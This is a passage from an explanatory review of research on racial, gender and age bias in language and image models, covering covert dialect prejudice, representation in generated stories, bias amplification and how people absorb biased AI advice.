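Hofmann and colleagues found that the adjectives GPT-4 most strongly associated with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". Psychologists have asked Americans to choose adjectives for racial groups since 1933, and the models' covert associations were more negative than any in those surveys. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, the models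 chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and 22.8% when the defendant used standard English.

These trials are artificial, since no court would decide a case on one tweet, but the comparison between dialects is still informative. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and found that a general bias against dialects or errors could not adequately explain the results.

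Hofmann and colleagues also write that training on human feedback "exacerbates" the discrepancy between covert and open stereotypes. When they compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, its successor trained with human feedback, the gap grew because open associations became more positive while covert ones barely changed. On a scale from −2 for very negative adjectives to 2 for very positive ones, open associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05, and covert ones from −1.15 to −1.03. This fits their explanation that most people recognise open racism and remove it, whereas developers had no step in place to look for prejudice against a dialect.

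Other measures suggest that human feedback did less to reduce even visible bias. *Bias of AI-generated content* compared news articles written by models with real ones from *The New York Times* and Reuters, measuring each race's share of the words that referred to race. The average gap between the models' articles and the real ones was about 40 percentage points for GPT-2, 24 for the largest GPT-3 model and 23 for ChatGPT. The margins of error for the last two overlap, so nearly all of the improvement came before human feedback. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the matched-guise method on other models and found that all of them had unfavourable associations with African Americans, even when the prompt named them.

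The newest dialect test gives little reason to think the problem has gone away. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models from 2024 (LLaMA-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4) rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for 12 traits on a scale from 1 to 5. The bias against African American English was mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but it grew when they rated both tweets of a pair together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect rose by about half. An employer who uses a model to shortlist applicants is asking it to compare them, so a test that scores one person at a time could miss much of the bias.

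Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating the dialect in the prompt often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons, although Hofmann and colleagues' work suggests it should reduce it. But when the models rated tweets separately, the label made two of the three models somewhat less biased. In the separate ratings, the effects were largest for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication, and smallest for determination. Some of this may be a judgement about informal writing rather than about the people who write that way, and the experiment has no third dialect that could separate the two.

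### Who appears in the stories

Models can also demean and omit people when the prompt contains no cue about race. For *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), Shieh, Vassel and colleagues had five models from 2023, including ChatGPT and Claude 2.0, write 500,000 very short stories about Americans at school, at work and in their private lives. Half of the prompts were neutral, such as one about two romantic partners on a date, and half gave one character more power, such as a star student who helps a struggling one. The researchers estimated the characters' race from their first names, using voter records in which people had stated their own race.

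In the neutral stories, between 71% and 84% of characters had names that suggested they were White, depending on the model and the setting. Compared with the US population, White characters were typically over-represented by a quarter to a third. Every other racial group was under-represented, and names strongly linked to Native Americans or Pacific Islanders hardly appeared. Fewer than 3% of the romances were between people of the same sex or involved a non-binary person.

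People from the missing groups did appear when a story included someone who needed help. Shieh and colleagues measured this by dividing a group's share of the weaker roles, in which a character needs help, by its share of the stronger ones. A result above 1 means the group has a larger share of the weaker roles than of the stronger ones. The pattern is clear in the raw counts for the school stories.

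| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is struggling in her Spanish class. John, the star student, teaches her Spanish.

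All the prompts described the main character as American, and the models seem to have associated that word with White characters. They then set the struggling student apart by making him or her foreign. This would explain both the omission in neutral stories and the subordination in the others.

The study's most extreme figures are less reliable than its counts. In Claude 2.0's stories, Latino boys were 1,308.6 times more likely to be the struggling student than the star, but so few of them were stars that a few more would sharply lower the ratio. A single name that a model uses often can also shift the result. "Amari", mostly a Black name, was nearly always a star student, and those stories all came from one model, Google's PaLM 2.

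### A caricature on Instagram

Meta launched AI-run profiles on Instagram and Facebook in September 2023. One was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of two" who wrote about Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Meta shut the profiles down after they went viral in 2025 and critics called Liv a caricature of Black culture (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Stereotypically Yours*). If Liv's remarks disparage anyone, they do so by implication, because they reduce a Black woman to a short list of holidays and dishes. None of them is an insult, and a real woman could make them all. Liv also resembles the company accounts that Deas and colleagues found in C4, which adopt a Black voice for commercial purposes.

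In *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it*, an interview study of disabled people, a woman who runs a youth conference recalls ChatGPT writing captions full of slang that she thought would offend Black readers.

To see whether personas like Liv follow a pattern, Wang and colleagues told three recent models, GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, to answer psychological questionnaires as a person of a given race and gender. The Asian male personas came out as more submissive than the White male ones in all three models. The Black, Hispanic and Indigenous male personas came out as more aggressive than the White male ones in Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, the two models with openly available weights. This is indirect evidence about how such companions behave, because a persona that reports getting into arguments on a questionnaire won't necessarily start one with a user.

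The researchers also interviewed 12 users of AI companions, who disagreed about which portrayals were stereotypes. Some objected to obvious signals of race but still expected a Black or Asian companion to respond in a culturally distinctive way. A developer who removed every such signal would satisfy some of these users and leave others with a companion that was White by default.

### Bias in the other direction

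Models sometimes favour groups that society disadvantages. Even in the stories from 2023, White girls were about four times as likely to be the star student as the struggling one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks had leading models screen job applicants and added realistic details, such as a company description and an instruction to be very selective. Where the models showed a bias, it consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates.

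Results from other hiring tests are mixed. In a 2025 study of about 361,000 made-up résumés, Jiafu An and colleagues found that models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men but gave Black men lower scores. These results fit neither the claim that models are now biased in favour of minorities nor the older claim that they are biased against women.

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after users found that it depicted German soldiers of the Second World War as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Pictures of a diverse German army give a false idea of who served in it and whom it persecuted.

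The reversals and the covert prejudice may both arise because developers correct for bias where they can easily see it, such as with a name on a résumé or the faces in a picture, and sometimes overcorrect. Dialect is harder to spot, so the original bias survives there. If so, the same model could favour an applicant called Jamal because of his name and then mark him down for the way he writes. The side-by-side test by Kondapally and colleagues counts against this explanation, because an explicit label made the results worse. A hiring test that varied both the name and the dialect would help show whether the explanation is right.

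### Is demeaning output a harm in itself?

Nearly everybody recognises the harm when a hiring tool marks someone down, but it is less clear what is wrong with a story about Maria that nobody acts on. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 survey, Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues urged researchers to treat representational harms as harmful in their own right. The rival view is that output does harm only if it changes what people believe or how they treat one another.

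The philosopher Deborah Hellman offers perhaps the best argument that disparagement is a harm in itself, although she was writing about discrimination, not AI. In *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* she argues that some acts are wrong because they demean people by treating them as having less moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning and on the power of whoever does it, so it can demean someone who doesn't feel hurt. Suppose a school's chatbot tells a Black pupil that her essay is surprisingly clever for someone who talks the way she does. She laughs, nobody else reads the remark, and her grade stays the same. Most people would still think the school owed her an apology. If only effects mattered, the school could ask her to prove the damage first, and the damage from one remark is usually too small to measure, even if a million such remarks do great damage.

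Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, by contrast, argues in *Born Free and Equal?* that discrimination is wrong because it makes people worse off. Judging AI output by the same standard has a clear advantage when people disagree about what is demeaning, as readers of C4 and users of AI companions did. Researchers can at least try to measure whether a portrayal lowers readers' opinion of a group or harms members who read it. Shieh and colleagues rely partly on such effects, citing experiments in which reminding people of a stereotype worsened their test performance.

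The effects view also deals better with statistical patterns, which make up most of the evidence on generated text. A single story in which a new pupil called Maria struggles at school demeans nobody, since new pupils often do struggle. But there are 13,580 of these stories and only 364 in which she is the star, and no ordinary reader sees them all. Although it is hard to say whom this ratio demeans, it could clearly do damage if thousands of readers each come away expecting slightly less of girls called Maria.

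Someone who thinks these portrayals are harmful in themselves could answer that a publisher whose novels always cast Latina girls as failing pupils would demean them, even if each novel was fine by itself. This argument is convincing when a company knows about the pattern and keeps selling the product, but less so when nobody has noticed the pattern, because something no one has seen can hardly have a social meaning. It is even harder to apply the argument to the adjectives in the dialect experiments, because the researchers calculated them from the models' internal probabilities and no user had asked for them. The adjectives show what could happen if someone used the model to rank applicants, which both views would condemn.

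The two views disagree about when Meta had reason to withdraw Liv's profile. If demeaning people is a harm in itself, Meta had reason as soon as it recognised that Liv was a caricature. If only effects count, it first needed some evidence that Liv had changed how people thought about Black women or treated them.

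## Do models only mirror society's bias, or enlarge it?

The story counts show that models stereotyped Maria, but not that they did so more than the text they learned from, which may cast Latina girls as struggling pupils just as often. To find out whether a model enlarges a bias, a researcher has to choose a baseline and measure the same bias in it.

### Three baselines, three answers

A simple measure of amplification is a group's share of the output minus its share of the baseline. If the baseline already favours that group, a positive result means the model amplifies the bias, and a negative result means it reduces it. For example, if an image generator depicted surveyors as men 80% of the time, the measure would be 80% minus men's share of the baseline.

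| Baseline | Men in the baseline | Men in the output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs used for training | 85% | 80% | −5 points (reduces the bias) |
| Working surveyors | 70% | 80% | +10 points (amplifies it) |
| What people believe about surveyors | 80% | 80% | 0 (matches it) |

All three rows are correct. A developer needs the first to decide whether to fix the model or its data. Someone worried that the pictures misinform schoolchildren about surveying needs the second. The third gives some idea of whether the pictures will change people's beliefs or just confirm them.

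Real output can be hard to classify as either mirroring or enlarging bias. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, had ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Most models made the main character a woman in 65% to 80% of stories or more. All ten wrote fewer men than either US labour statistics or people's ratings of how male each job seems would suggest. But when the researchers ranked the jobs from most male to most female, every model's order was closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics, though sometimes only slightly. For GPT-4o, the rank correlation was 0.57 with the ratings and 0.54 with the statistics, where 1 means an identical order.

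A model can depart from a baseline by shifting every occupation towards one group, or by making jobs that already lean one way lean further. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, estimate the two effects separately, and a single average does not distinguish them. Gupta and Brown, for example, report that four versions of Stable Diffusion depicted women 20 to 31 percentage points less often than labour statistics would suggest. The shortfall was larger in occupations associated with women, at 26 to 46 points. They call this amplification, but it is mainly a shift towards men, because showing too few women in such jobs makes the jobs look less typically female.

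### Why the likeliest answer exaggerates a majority

Training a model for accuracy can make it enlarge a bias in its data. Suppose 100 photographs show people cooking, 67 of them women, and the model can't make out the person in any of them. If it answers "woman" every time, it gets 67 right. If it answers "woman" at random 67% of the time, it gets only about 56 right. Training that rewards accuracy therefore favours the first policy, which turns a 67% majority into 100%.

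Now suppose the person is clearly visible in half the photographs. The model labels those correctly, so 67% of them are labeled "woman", and it labels all of the other half "woman". Overall, it labels about 84% of the photographs "woman".

The best-known measurement of bias amplification has the same two figures, and I chose the half-and-half split to match it.

 

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system on photographs labelled with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 67% of the cooks in the training photographs, but the system labelled 84% of the cooks in new photographs as women. It clearly guessed a lot, since it got the activity and a participant's role right only about 24% of the time.

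Cooking was an extreme case. Across 212 activities, the average amplification was 5 points, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. Activities that were already very skewed tended to become more so. For example, men were 88% of the people tuning something in the training data and 100% in the system's output. Across 66 kinds of object in a second collection of photographs, the average amplification was 3.6 points. When Zhao and colleagues forced the system's gender ratios to stay close to those in the training data, amplification fell by 40% to 48% and accuracy barely changed.

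Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticise this measure for ignoring how common each group is overall. If men are 70% of everyone in a collection, an object that appears with men 60% of the time is disproportionately associated with women, yet the measure counts it as biased towards men. The measure also combines two kinds of error. A system may wrongly infer that a blurred figure is a woman because the setting is a kitchen, or that a person is cooking because she is a woman. In a controlled experiment, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, found that amplification occurred mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the thing the model had to identify, which suggests that the second kind of error dominated.

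Better engineering won't always prevent amplification. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that even the best possible classifier can amplify bias if the evidence in each example is less informative than knowing which answer is more common. The same tendency may help explain a result from Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, who trained an image classifier on people's slightly skewed judgements and found that it enlarged the skew.

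Systems that generate text or pictures can draw at random from the probabilities they have learned instead of always choosing the most likely answer. In principle, this would keep a 67% majority at 67%, but in practice they often choose the majority almost every time. Van der Linden and colleagues had four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations. For most occupations, each model gave nearly everyone the same gender. Almost all the housekeepers were Hispanic. Overall, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points below the official figure, and the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points above the official figure. Part of the White shortfall may come from a difference in classification, because official statistics can record one person as both White and Hispanic, and the models rarely gave anyone two labels.

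The settings used to generate images also affect how skewed a model's output is, so there may be no single figure for how biased a model is. In *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues varied "guidance", which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. The same model's output was more skewed than its training data at high guidance and less skewed at low guidance. In a separate test, the share of men among the lawyers Stable Diffusion depicted ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, depending on how many steps the program took to produce each image.

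### How much of the amplification comes from the prompt?

Even comparing a model's output with its training data can mislead. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with the captioned web images it was trained on. Women were 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% in the generated ones, which looks like clear amplification.

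The difference comes from the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For instance, 68% of the captions for female mechanics stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The researchers' prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender. Among training images whose captions also left gender out, only 10% of the engineers were women, the same share as in the model's output.

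Captions and prompts differ in other ways too. A training caption with the word "president" may describe the head of a local business association, whereas the model responds to "a photo of the face of a president" by depicting a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also tried a baseline of captions worded similarly to the prompts. They measured amplification as the output's distance from an even gender split minus the baseline's distance.

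| Training images used as the baseline | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 points |

When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 points for captions that didn't state gender.

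About a third of the original figure thus remains after both corrections, but the amount varies by prompt. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts, and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" someone in an occupation. Some of the remainder could come from further mismatches that nobody has identified, or from the separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to interpret prompts, whose training data are not public. The 0.68-point figure is best read as a lower bound, since hardly anyone writes prompts that copy a training caption.

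The objection convincingly explains where the skew comes from, but it is much less reassuring for people who use the pictures. A textbook publisher who types "engineer" still gets 10% women, and those pictures may end up in another model's training data. The objection also doesn't apply to the cooking result, because Zhao and colleagues tested their system on photographs from the same collection as its training data. The captions also show bias. If people write "female engineer" for a woman and "engineer" for a man, a model that learns to treat engineers as men by default has faithfully copied that habit.

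### Women's ages, from photographs to résumés

In their study of women's ages, Guilbeault and colleagues compare some results with the real workforce and others with people's existing beliefs, so the two sets of results support different conclusions.

The researchers collected 657,035 pictures of faces from Google searches for 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", in August 2020. Online workers sorted the faces into seven age bands and, on average, placed women about a third of a band younger than men. Other collections, which brought the total to nearly 1.4 million images and videos, gave the true ages of celebrities. Women were on average 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb and 3.27 years younger on Wikipedia. These gaps may accurately reflect whom the film industry hires, in which case the pictures reproduce an existing bias without adding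 to it.

The comparison with the US census is better evidence of distortion. The census figures did not give age by gender for each occupation, so the researchers compared five broad industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they used, but in Google's pictures the men were older. Compared with the workforce, the pictures amplified bias, although the search engine may only have returned what was on the web. Across industries, ages in the pictures correlated only weakly with ages in the census (0.13). The age gap correlated even more weakly with an occupation's status or pay (0.04 to 0.11). A correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1% of the variation, so the claim that the gap is widest in high-status jobs describes a slight tendency.

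The association was much stronger in text. In GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, the more a category was associated with men, the more it was associated with old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models, from the early Word2Vec to GPT-4, showed the same pattern. This suggests that the models inherited the association, since it appeared in models built in different ways from different text. The results can't show that the models amplified it, because the researchers did not measure the association separately in the training text.

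The November 2023 experiment gave each of its 459 participants 22 of 54 occupations. A control group searched only for unrelated things and also estimated ages, which provided a baseline of existing beliefs. The 5.46-year gap between the estimates of participants who found a woman and those who found a man overstates the pictures' effect, because participants chose their own pictures. Compared with the control group, those who chose a woman guessed 1.75 years lower and those who chose a man guessed 0.64 years higher, a total difference of 2.39 years.

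A more useful figure accounts for what people already believed. Control participants guessed 2.15 years lower for jobs they believed women usually did. This gap was 0.84 years wider among participants who had searched for pictures, which is evidence that searching amplified an existing belief by roughly two-fifths. The comparison is imperfect because the gap for searchers is based on the gender in the picture they chose, while the gap for control participants is based on the gender they associated with the job.

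For the ChatGPT part of the study, GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote about 40,000 résumés in June 2024. Most were for applicants with given names, and these produced the 1.6-year age gap. When the model chose the applicant's gender itself, the gap was 1.3 years. Older applicants scored only slightly higher. Age and score had a correlation of 0.27, but once the researchers held occupation and name constant, each extra year added only about 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 100. Each year added about 0.04 points more for men than for women, which would amount to 1.2 points over 30 years. That could still decide who gets an interview if a recruiter takes only the top few of many applicants. Young men, however, scored lower than young women.

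Guilbeault and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT amplifies the bias. It does when compared with a workforce that has no systematic age gap, but it may not when compared with people's beliefs. ChatGPT's gap of 1.6 years is smaller than the control group's 2.15 years, though the two figures measure somewhat different things. The training data are secret, and Guilbeault says in Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women* that the causal explanation is "likely complex". The sociologist Ana Macanovic, quoted in Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online*, more safely writes that models "actively reproduced" the biased perceptions.

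### Groups of interacting models

Developers increasingly have several models, or several copies of one, exchange messages before settling on an answer. These agents could correct or reinforce one another's biases. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave groups of four agents questions that invited a stereotyped answer, when the correct answer was that nobody could know. The agents answered separately, then discussed the question for up to four rounds.

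In the ordinary runs, no agent had instructions to be biased, but many had instructions to represent a social group and some to compete. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1-mini conversations on one of the three tests that ended without a stereotyped answer.

| Agents' identities | One agent | Four cooperating | Four debating | Four competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
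| Groups not in conflict | 91.7 | 90.4 | 88.0 | 71.8 |
| Groups in conflict | 86.4 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 26.7 |

When agents had no identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference for this model. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller open model, got worse, falling from 66.0% to 59.6% when its agents cooperated. The drop to 26.7% occurred when agents had to speak for rival groups and try to win. The study's main finding, that interaction can more than triple the number of stereotyped answers, also comes from competing agents with conflicting identities, this time running on Qwen-2.5-7B. An office that uses four agents to check invoices has little reason to give them conflicting identities and make them compete.

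The measure also makes groups look worse than single agents, because a conversation fails if any agent ends with a stereotyped answer. Four agents have more chances to fail than one, even if none influences the others. The researchers also counted biased answers over successive rounds, which avoids this problem. That count still shows stereotypes spreading, mostly in the first round of discussion.

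In a separate set of runs, Nguyen and colleagues gave every agent a neutral identity and instructed one or more of them to favour or disadvantage a particular group. Teams of agents running on GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly stable, but those running on Llama-3.1-8B deteriorated noticeably when only two of 16 agents had the instruction. These runs test how well a team resists sabotage, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary discussion enlarges a bias.

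Other studies disagree about how general the effect is. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) reports that stereotypes developed among agents with no predefined biases and grew stronger over more rounds, particularly once some agents had authority over others. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias grew under many ways of organising a group of agents, even when each agent showed little bias alone. But *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a system by Klisura and colleagues in which agents had specialised roles, including converting dialect into standard language. This could reduce differences in how well the system answered speakers of different dialects.

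## Do people take on the biases of the systems they use?

A recruiter can follow a biased recommendation without coming to share the bias. If she interviews the men at the top of an AI system's list because she is in a hurry, her choices will be as skewed as the list, but they may return to normal once the system is gone. If she has gradually learned from the list what a good candidate looks like, her choices will stay skewed even after the firm stops using it. Either way, the firm's records will show mostly men, which is enough to keep the cycle going. Showing that she has learned the bias is much harder than showing that she follows it, because an experimenter has to measure her judgement without the system's advice.

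### From people to a network and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the fullest test of this kind of learning. Its main task had a correct answer and did not involve social groups. Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces for half a second per array and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but participants gave that answer 53% of the time. Most of this small bias came from the first of four blocks of trials (56.7%), and it had nearly disappeared in the later blocks (51.9%).

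The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as more sad, for the same reason as with the photographs of cooks. When a network can't learn much from an example, it does best by guessing the more common answer. People's answers were right only 63% of the time, so they contained a lot that no network could have predicted. To check this explanation, Glickman and Sharot kept the skew in the training labels at 3 points and varied how many of the labels were correct.

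| Labels used for training | Correct labels | Skew towards "more sad" in the labels | Skew in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| The true answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

With random labels, the network could learn only that "more sad" was slightly more common, so it gave that answer every time. Judgements of job applicants are probably at least as noisy as judgements of faces, so a slight average prejudice in a firm's past decisions could become a large one in a model trained on them.

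In the last stage, 50 new people judged 150 arrays by themselves and called 49.9% of them more sad, so they started with practically no bias. They then judged 300 more with the network. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did 33% of the time when the two disagreed. Their first answers matter most, because they gave them before seeing the network's and so can't have been copying it. In those answers they called 56.3% of the arrays more sad, and the share rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

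The first group's bias was 3 points, while the last group's averaged about 6 and finished above 11. If every trip round the loop had the same effect, g in the toy model would be at least 2, and the bias would grow until people called every array sad. However, the experiment didn't test a second trip, because nobody trained another network on the answers of the people whom the first one had changed. Participants who worked alone lost most or all of their bias with practice, so a network that learned from people who had spent some time without the first one might have had little bias to pick up.

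### The answers or the label?

Glickman and Sharot also ran a version without any AI. A new group saw the first group's answers to 100 arrays and then judged ten new ones. They judged 54.8% of these to be more sad, which is statistically no different from the first group's 53%. Another 50 people then worked with those answers as others had worked with the network, and their own judgements barely changed (51.5%, compared with 50.6% beforehand). The bias therefore passed from the first group to the second without growing, and the last group did not pick it up.

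In this comparison, the network's answers were more skewed than people's, and participants also knew that the network's answers came from an AI. The researchers separated these two factors by telling some participants the wrong source for the answers.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose they believed they were | How often they gave way in a disagreement | Their own "more sad" answers, first to last block |
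|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 32.7% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 16.8% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 31.8% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11.3% | No detectable rise |

Whether people gave way depended mostly on the label. They did so about a third of the time if they thought they were dealing with an AI, and half as often or less if they thought it was a person. How much their own first answers changed depended on both the label and the answers they saw. Participants in the third row saw answers that were only about 55% "more sad", and by the last block their own answers had reached the same level. They apparently learned nearly all of another person's bias when they thought that person was a machine. That may have been sensible, since people have reason to expect a trained system to be good at such a task.

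A second experiment gives a much lower estimate of how much bias people take on. In it, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right, with help from three simple programs. One program overstated the figure by 25 points on average. People's own estimates, which they again gave first, rose from 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. In a follow-up that used only the biased program, for five blocks, their bias reached 5 points. People therefore took on between a twelfth and a fifth of the program's bias, compared with about two-fifths of the network's in the experiment with faces. The size of this effect clearly varies with the task and the length of exposure, so no single laboratory figure applies to every case.

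In the same experiment, people became more accurate after working with a program that was always right. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a longer follow-up, error fell by 3.6 points. Participants said that the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were equally large. If people underestimate how much a biased system influences them, they are unlikely to correct for its influence.

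### Pictures of financial managers

Only one of the main experiments concerned social groups. Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers. A hundred participants looked at six faces at a time (one man and one woman from each of three groups, White, Asian and Black) and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times before and again after seeing the generated pictures, which appeared three at a time for a second and a half. They chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract fractal patterns instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

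Most of the rise was offset by a drop in the share of Asian women, from 20.2% to 17.1%. The other groups' shares fell by about a percentage point or less. The difference between the experimental and control groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers replicated the result in a follow-up with a slightly different task. The finding also fits the image-search experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, in which pictures changed people's estimates of workers' ages, and the work of Madalina Vlasceanu and David Amodio on gender in search results.

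A second and a half is a realistic viewing time, since people look at a picture on their phones for 1.7 seconds on average. The rest of the procedure is less realistic. Participants answered a question about financial managers, saw pictures they were told an AI had made to show financial managers, and then answered the same question again. Some may have guessed from the pictures what the researchers expected, which the control group could not have done from fractals. Others may have treated the pictures as information about who does the job, which would be more a mistake about the pictures than a change of attitude towards anyone. The experiment ended after the second answer, and Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the effect lasts. They suggest that this depends on how long people use a system and how obvious its bias is.

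### Following the advice on the screen

The evidence that people follow biased advice while the advice is visible is stronger. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen applicants for 16 jobs, half of them well paid, such as construction manager, and half badly paid, such as housekeeper. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Their résumés indicated this through their names and their membership of student and heritage societies. These four were about equally well qualified and the fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who paid attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

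Without any advice, participants chose a White majority for the well-paid jobs 49% of the time. The researchers then showed them preset recommendations that participants believed came from an AI. When these favoured White candidates 74% of the time, a rate based on the behaviour of three real language models, participants chose a White majority 75% of the time. When the researchers reversed the recommendations, participants did so only 25% of the time. The effects were largest when the recommendations included every candidate from one group and none from the other. Participants then favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time, whichever group it was.

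Participants followed the AI's advice almost exactly, even when it went against common stereotypes. Neither their stated beliefs about race and competence nor their scores on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair words and pictures, helped predict their choices. Participants who rated the recommendations as poor followed them less, but were still 45 points less likely to choose a White majority when the AI recommended only non-White candidates for a well-paid job.

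The study's design made the AI's advice unusually easy to follow, though. The four main candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by letting the AI break the tie. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to what happens when one candidate is clearly stronger. The finding is still relevant to real hiring, because recruiters also face near-ties, especially around the cut-off for an interview, and a consistent tie-breaker could exclude a lot of people.

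In *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article for the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) argue that laws which rely on a human reviewer to catch a system's bias will therefore fall short. The experiment supports this argument. They also write that AI can change people without their knowledge, but the evidence for this is weaker. Participants always did the trial without advice first and were not tested again without it, so nobody knows whether they had any new preference after the advice stopped.

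People also absorb bias into their own writing. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a June 2026 experiment, participants read a biography and wrote an essay recommending a career for the person in it. When writers had help from a deliberately biased language model, 71% of the essays recommended a job typical of the person's gender, compared with 45% in the control group and 39% with a neutrally configured model. Writers who used the neutral model recommended jobs associated with men to 62% of the men and 60% of the women, so the 39% figure partly reflects a tilt towards men's jobs for everybody. As in the hiring study, people made their recommendations while using the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the effect lasts after they stop.

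### After the system is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people take on an AI's biases by having them diagnose an invented disease from invented tissue samples, which were squares filled with dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that a majority of dark cells meant disease, and the other half learned the reverse. Some of them saw a suggested diagnosis above each sample, supposedly from an AI. The suggestions were right for 50 of the 60 samples and always wrong for the ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. These errors weren't hard to spot, since people without help misjudged only about 6% of such samples.

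With the AI's help, people misjudged far more of the 40/60 samples, and they kept making many of these errors when they had to work alone. The table gives the share they got wrong. Its last two rows come from a follow-up, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
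| 2023, second experiment | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, third experiment | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, first experiment | AI without a warning, then alone | 29% | 19% |
| 2026, first experiment | AI with a warning that 20% of its advice was wrong, then alone | 13% | 7% |

The fourth row is perhaps the most discouraging. These people had just done the task well by themselves, yet they still adopted the AI's errors when they began using it. About 81% of the participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made mistakes.

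Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for why the errors persisted. People who have relied on a system may need time to start looking carefully again, in which case the errors should soon disappear. Or they may have learned a wrong rule from the system's suggestions, which could last longer. Some of the evidence supports the second explanation. In the second phase, participants also saw five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer and had never been labelled by the AI. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI put an average of 3.7 of the five in the category that its errors favoured, compared with 2.7 among people who had not used it yet. The gap was smaller in the second experiment (2.9 and 2.2).

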